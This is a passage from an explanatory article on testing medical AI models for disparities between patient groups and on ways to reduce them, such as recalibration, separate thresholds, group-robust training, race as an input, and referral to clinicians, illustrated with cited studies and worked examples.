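Small decisions about a test's design can change its conclusion. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, therefore want evaluators to document the choices they made and the reasons for them. In radiology, a multinational team found pitfalls in the choice of datasets, the definitions of demographic groups and the statistics, as Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* reports. For the imaginary model that flags enlarged hearts, a plan might look like this:

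1. State the use and the harm. The hospital will offer a heart ultrasound only to patients whom the model flags, so the main harm is a missed enlarged heart. The main measure is sensitivity at the hospital's own threshold.
2. Choose the comparisons before anyone sees a result. The team might compare women with men, patients over 60 with younger ones, Black patients with White patients, and Black women with everyone else. It should also decide how large a gap would matter, such as ten percentage points.
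3. Get independent labels. Offer an ultrasound to a random sample from each group, whether or not the model flagged them, and don't show the model's scores to the people who read the scans.
4. Recruit enough patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 70%, one comparison needs about 290 patients with enlarged hearts in each group. With four comparisons and a cutoff of 1.25% for each, it needs about 410.
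5. Report sensitivity, the false positive rate and calibration for each group, with margins of error. Add AUC to help locate the fault.
6. Repeat the comparisons after weighting for age and for the X-ray view, and publish both versions. If a gap disappears only after weighting for the view, the team should examine how the model handles images from portable machines.
7. Look for gaps in other groups too, but confirm them on new patients.

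The fourth step costs the most. If 10% of patients have an enlarged heart, finding 410 cases takes about 4,100 ultrasounds per group. The hospital could save money by scanning everyone the model flags but only a random fifth of the rest, and counting each person in that fifth five times. This would widen the margin of error, because the estimate of missed cases would depend on fewer people. Several hospitals could also share the work, provided they report their results separately as well as together.

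A hospital working alone may have only 100 patients with the condition in each group. If it measures a sensitivity of 80% in both groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points. Its report should say that the model could still be missing about 11 more of every 100 patients with the condition in one group than in the other.

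## What else can reduce a disparity that data cannot remove?

Suppose a test confirms that the imaginary heart model finds 90% of enlarged hearts in subgroup A and 50% in subgroup B, and the hospital can't get better data on B. Its options depend partly on who controls the model. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* recommends that an organization change the training method if it can retrain its model, and adjust the thresholds if a vendor supplies a model it can't retrain.

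### Correcting the scores or moving the threshold

The heart model predicted an average risk of 6% in subgroup B, where 10% of patients had an enlarged heart. Recalibration corrects scores that are too low or too high. Developers take patients from the subgroup whose outcomes they know and fit a formula that turns each old score into a more accurate one. A simple version multiplies the odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk:

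new odds = k × old odds

With k = 1.75, a score of 6% becomes 10% and a score of 12.5% becomes 20%. The AUC within the subgroup does not change.

Suppose the hospital offers a heart scan to anyone with a score of at least 12.5%. The scores are right in subgroup A, but a patient in B with a score of 12.5% really has a 20% risk. People in B therefore must be at higher risk than people in A to be offered a scan. The hospital can either recalibrate B's scores or lower B's threshold to about 7.5%. Both changes flag the same people. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients in B, and its last column shows what matching A's sensitivity would require.

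| Subgroup B | Same threshold as A | Threshold lowered to 7.5% | Threshold lowered until sensitivity matches A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Ill and missed | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 195 | 450 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 22% | 50% |
| Flags that are correct | 36% | 26% | 17% |

With the 7.5% threshold, the hospital finds 20 more ill patients and sends 105 more healthy people for a scan. Ill people in B benefit, while healthy people in B bear the worry, the lost time and any charge. If the scanner is busy, patients in both groups wait longer. If it has no free appointments, the hospital has to raise A's threshold to make room, and some ill people in A will go without a scan.

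*Net benefit* is a way to weigh these costs, which *Preparing for the bedside* applies to a model that predicts postpartum depression. For a threshold risk t, at which a scan is only just worthwhile, it is

net benefit = (ill patients flagged) − (healthy patients flagged) × t / (1 − t)

A hospital that scans people once their risk reaches 12.5% in effect accepts seven unnecessary scans for each enlarged heart it finds. By that standard, the net benefit per 1,000 patients in B is 37 with the original threshold, 42 with the corrected one and 26 with equal sensitivity. Correcting B's scores therefore increases the net benefit, while forcing equal sensitivity makes it lower than with the original threshold. The extra people flagged in the last column have an average risk of about 7%, and nobody in A gets a scan at that risk. The hospital would need a reason to scan people in B at a lower risk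 than people in A, such as evidence that a missed diagnosis does more harm in B because patients there find it harder to come back.

Recalibration also depends on correct labels. If doctors had overlooked half of the enlarged hearts in B, the records would show a prevalence of 5%, and recalibration would lower the scores when it should raise them.

NYC Health + Hospitals, a public system that treats many of New York's poorer patients, tried separate thresholds on two of its own models. Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*. The team tried to reduce differences by race and ethnicity in an asthma model and by insurance in a hospital readmission model. They counted a repair as successful if it brought the differences in sensitivity below five percentage points, reduced accuracy by less than 10% and changed the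 number of alerts by less than 20%. Separate thresholds met all three conditions. Another method, which reclassifies only patients close to the threshold according to their group, failed to meet all three. The limits on accuracy and alerts are useful because a hospital that sets them must decide in advance how much accuracy it will give up, and how large a change in alerts it will accept, to narrow the gap.

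Reducing a disparity can have serious drawbacks. In *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, a threshold-based correction raised sensitivity in every group but lowered accuracy and increased false alarms. The researchers could have shrunk the gaps further, but they required at least 50% accuracy, which is a low minimum for a model that labels people as likely to have an addiction.

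### Training for the worst-served group

Separate thresholds can't help a model tell ill and healthy patients apart. For that, developers have to change the model. Ordinary training minimizes the average error across all patients, so a group that makes up a fifth of the data counts for a fifth of the result. A method called GroupDRO instead minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst:

choose the model with the smallest value of max(error_A, error_B)

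Suppose one model has error rates of 5% in group A and 20% in group B, and another has 9% and 14%. If A makes up 80% of the patients, the average errors are 8% and 10%. Ordinary training would produce the first model and GroupDRO the second, which is better for B and worse for A. Other methods penalize the gap itself, or internal numbers that can be used to predict a patient's group.

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) was the first large comparison of such methods in medical imaging. The researchers trained more than 7,000 models on ten collections of images, including chest X-rays, eye photographs and brain scans, and compared ordinary training with ten alternatives. None of the alternatives was significantly better, either on patients from the same source or on patients from elsewhere. Sometimes the method mattered less than how the researchers chose the final model from the many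 candidates each method produced. Choosing the one with the best overall score tended to favor the majority.

The evidence has changed only a little since then. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested 13 methods on seven image collections and tuned each one separately. Many methods still did not reliably beat ordinary training tuned with the same care, so some of the gains in earlier papers may have come from weak baselines. Random augmentation, in which developers vary the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colors, was the only method that avoided harm to both groups in all seven collections. However, only two of the collections were medical, and both contained skin images.

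Newer methods go beyond the error rate. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026), published in August, describes one that makes a model about equally certain of its answers in every group. The underlying paper is Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*. Their models compare an image with written descriptions, and the method works as follows:

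1. For each training image, subtract the model's score for the best wrong description from its score for the right one. A large positive margin means the model is confidently right, and a margin near zero means it is unsure.
2. Collect the margins for each group, such as women aged 40 or under.
3. Measure how far apart the groups' distributions of margins are.
4. Add that distance, multiplied by 0.5, to the ordinary training error, so that the model improves on both at once.

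The method has an advantage over separate thresholds because developers need patients' characteristics only during training. The researchers tested it on photographs of skin lesions, grouped by age and sex, and on eye images for glaucoma, grouped by age, sex and race. The "largest gap" in the table is the difference in sensitivity, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served groups. The researchers also published the number of missed cases in each group, but the gaps calculated from those counts differ from the gaps in the table.

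| | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancers missed, out of 379 | 64 | 46 |
| Largest gap, as reported | 50 | 26 |
| Largest gap, from the counts | 28 | 20 |
| Glaucoma cases missed, out of 721 | 549 | 521 |
| Largest gap, as reported | 41 | 31 |
| Largest gap, from the counts | 30 | 32 |

The skin result is encouraging on either calculation, because the model missed fewer cancers in all six groups. But the smallest groups had only 8 and 13 cancers, so one patient can move the gap by several points. The glaucoma result is much weaker, because the counts suggest that the gap did not narrow, and the model still missed 72% of cases. The researchers repeated each experiment three times, and the two sets of figures may come from different runs. On skin images from another source, the gap was again smaller with the new method (15 points versus 23), but AUC fell from 0.97 to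 0.76, about the same as with ordinary training.

GroupDRO did poorly in the same experiments. With ordinary training, women aged 40 or under had the lowest AUC in the skin data, at 0.84. GroupDRO should have helped them most, but their AUC with it was 0.83. One possible reason is that the group had so few cancers that a model could fit those in the training data without learning anything useful about new ones.

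A training method can also target the wrong kind of equality. *FairMed-VLM* (2026) reports that across six sets of medical images, its method raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3% and cut the demographic parity gap from 14.2% to 6.2%. Demographic parity means that a model flags the same share of every group. But if a disease is twice as common in one group, the model should flag that group more often. A smaller parity gap also doesn't show that missed diagnoses became more equal. Omnicuris (2026) summarizes a project in which a correction made error rates less equal. The correction improved other measures of fairness in patients with diabetes, but those gains did not recur in Medicare claims.

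### Levelling down

A gap also closes when the better-served group does worse, and reporting only the gap makes this levelling down look like progress. Zong and colleagues cite research showing that powerful image models often reach equality this way, and that both groups sometimes end up worse off.

Tan, Hu and Zhang check for it by comparing each group with itself. A correction passes if, for every group a,

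error_a (corrected model) ≤ error_a (well-tuned ordinary model)

The next table applies this to some of their results on about 10,000 skin images, which they grouped by whether the patient was younger or older. They measured AUC, so higher is better.

| Method | AUC, worse-served group | AUC, better-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.847 | 0.888 | 0.041 |
| Penalty on the gap (GapReg) | 0.826 | 0.856 | 0.031 |
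| GroupDRO | 0.840 | 0.890 | 0.050 |
| Random augmentation | 0.847 | 0.897 | 0.050 |
| Resampling (Bias Mimicking) | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.030 |

The penalty left a smaller gap than augmentation did, but it lowered AUC in both groups. Augmentation raised AUC in one group and did not change it in the other, so no patient would have a reason to prefer the model with the penalty. Bias Mimicking, which changes how often each kind of case appears in training, narrowed the gap and improved performance in both groups. Differences of a point or less may be due to chance. GapReg and GroupDRO each led to worse performance for both groups in five of the seven collections.

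*Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) shows how easy levelling down is to miss. The researchers trained models to distinguish two types of heart failure, one in which the heart pumps weakly and one in which it pumps normally but doesn't relax properly. The two types need different treatments, and doctors usually need an ultrasound to tell them apart. The researchers used 3,853 chest X-rays from the Boston archive and tried two remedies. One was augmentation, in which they slightly rotated, stretched or shifted the training images. The other was to average the image model's prediction with that of a second model that used each patient's age, sex, race and other illnesses.

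| | AUC, Black patients | AUC, White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.736 | 0.612 | 0.124 |
| X-ray with augmentation | 0.777 | 0.647 | 0.130 |
| With augmentation and patient information | 0.712 | 0.736 | 0.024 |
| The same, without race | 0.740 | 0.682 | 0.058 |

Augmentation raised AUC for both groups but left the gap about as wide as before. Adding the patient information nearly closed it, and Shu and colleagues report a reduction of up to 83% in the largest gap. AUC rose nine points for White patients but fell more than six for Black patients, for whom the X-ray model had worked better. The gap between age groups also widened slightly. The test included only 50 Black patients, and the 95% interval for their final AUC is 0.557 to 0.843, so the drop may be due to chance. If it is, part of the narrowing may be too.

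A loss to the better-served group is sometimes acceptable. Zong and colleagues distinguish scarce resources, such as intensive-care beds, from diagnosis. Giving a bed to one patient means refusing it to another, so a fairer division leaves someone worse off. Reading one person's X-ray correctly takes nothing from anyone else, so in diagnosis it makes more sense to improve results for the worst-served group as much as possible. A hospital should therefore ask for each group's results before and after a correction, with margins of error, and ask who gained from any loss.

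### Should race be an input?

Developers can also give the model each patient's group as an input. This is least controversial for sex, which directly affects the risk of some diseases. Race is more difficult, because it is mostly a proxy for other things, such as where people live, how doctors have treated them and how complete their records are.

Racial differences in data quality are one argument for including race in a clinical model. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, studied predictions of colorectal cancer. A family history of the disease was a weaker predictor for Black participants than for White ones, which they attribute to less reliable records. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and placed more Black participants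 in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of Black and White patients, and 20% of each group have a family history of cancer. Those patients have a cancer risk of 8%, and the rest have a risk of 2%. White patients' records are complete, but Black patients' records omit half of the family histories. Among 100 Black patients, 90 will have no recorded history, but 10 of those 90 will have a family history. The average risk for the 90 is 2.7%, compared with 2% for White patients with no recorded history. A model that doesn't use race will estimate a risk of about 2.4% for everyone with no recorded history. If the hospital screens people above 2.5%, it will invite none of them. If it uses a model that includes race, it will invite all 90 Black patients, including the 10 whose family history is missing.

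The strongest practical objection to using race is that it is useful here only when patients haven't been asked about their family history. Eighty of the 90 have no family history, and the model has raised their estimated risk because of gaps in other people's records. Asking every patient about their relatives would identify the 10 who have a family history without raising the estimates for the other 80.

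In other data, including race has done the opposite of what its defenders hope. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained models on 376,211 emergency visits in Boston to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They trained versions with and without race, 50 times each. Including race hardly changed the overall AUC (0.838 without it and 0.839 with it), but it changed how the errors were distributed.

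| | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | False positive rate without race | False positive rate with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 65% | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Black | 54% | 43% | 11% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 39% | 10% | 6% |

The hospital had admitted 43% of White patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. With race as an input, the model could use those rates, and it lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic patients. When the researchers shuffled the race labels, the shift largely disappeared. If the admission rates reflect how ill the patients were, the new scores are more accurate, and the hospital could restore sensitivity by lowering the threshold. But if doctors sent home Black patients they would have admitted had the patients been White, the model has learned that bias.

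These two studies disagree less than they seem to. Zink and colleagues used race to make up for an unreliable input, and their label was a cancer diagnosis. Licoppe and colleagues predicted a decision by doctors, which may itself be unequal. Adding race helps a model reproduce its label more closely, which is an advantage only if the label is sound. Even a cancer diagnosis isn't an entirely reliable label, because people who are never screened may be diagnosed late.

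Either side could cite the heart-failure study. When Shu and colleagues removed race, the AUC gap between Black and White patients more than doubled, from 0.024 to 0.058, which they took as a sign that race had helped to narrow it. But without race, AUC rose for Black patients, from 0.712 to 0.740, and fell by about 0.05 for White patients. Race is the same for every White patient, so it can help rank them only by changing how the model uses its other information. A loss that large is surprising, and some of it may be variation between training runs.

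Other objections concern the categories themselves. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* analyzes submissions from 42 respondents, including medical organizations, technology companies and government agencies. Some argued that race is a social construct and that the recorded variable doesn't cover everyone. The Boston records, for example, contained 33 different entries for race and ethnicity, which Licoppe and colleagues reduced to five by keeping the first word of each. A patient with one Black and one White parent has no obvious place among the five, and might receive a different score depending on what a clerk typed. Critics also fear that using race in a formula leads clinicians to see it as a biological cause of disease, so that nobody looks for the real cause.

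Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't guarantee that a model ignores it either, since a model can often infer race from an X-ray. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be more appropriate for checking a model than for making predictions, which is a sensible default. A hospital could make an exception if the labels are trustworthy, using race improves predictions for the group it is meant to help, and nobody can yet measure the factors race stands in for. In the United States, the federal rule on discrimination by decision tools would still apply.

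### Referring uncertain cases to a clinician

Another remedy is to use the model only for the clear cases and send the rest to a doctor. A hospital might refer anyone whose score falls between 40% and 60%. If one group's scores fall in that range more often, a larger share of that group will see a doctor.

Referring uncertain cases to a doctor works only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. The glaucoma study by Zhang, Dunn and colleagues included a group of about 110 White women aged 60 or under. Before the model received any training on the eye images, 63% of its scores for these women fell between 40% and 60%, and its sensitivity was 80%. After ordinary training, only 4% of the scores were in that range, and sensitivity was 17%. The model had learned to confidently label nearly all of them healthy. Referring the women with scores in that range would have sent only four or five of them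 to a doctor, although about 37 had glaucoma and the model missed most of those cases.

A hospital should therefore measure, for each group, how many of the model's mistakes its referral rule would catch. It could also refer a random sample of the patients whom the model confidently clears. This would reveal a failure like this one, though it wouldn't find every patient affected. Or the hospital could send everyone in the group to a doctor, which means not using the model for them. None of this helps if the doctors make the same mistakes, as the primary-care physicians in the dermatology simulation did with dark skin.

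### Deciding not to use the model

When no correction is good enough, the hospital can decline to use the model, either for everyone or for the patients it serves badly. That decision should depend on the care those patients would otherwise receive. Even with the new training method, the glaucoma model found only 200 of 721 cases. In a town with no eye clinic, those 200 people could get treatment in time, provided that nobody tells the other 521 their eyes are healthy. If the model replaced an examination that finds most cases, hundreds of people would miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have received.

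Withholding a model has drawbacks too. If it works well in subgroup A and badly in B, switching it off for everyone deprives A of a benefit without helping B, which is levelling down again. Using it only for A avoids that, but widens the difference in care unless the hospital uses some of the time saved to examine patients in B. Staff would also have to decide who belongs to B, using the same unreliable categories that make race a poor input.

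The case against using a model is clearest when its label is flawed. A model that predicts which patients doctors would have admitted in the past can be accurate, well calibrated and equally sensitive in every group, yet still recommend discharge for patients like those whom doctors wrongly sent home. Adjusting the threshold or adding a training penalty cannot correct this without separate evidence of who needed admission.
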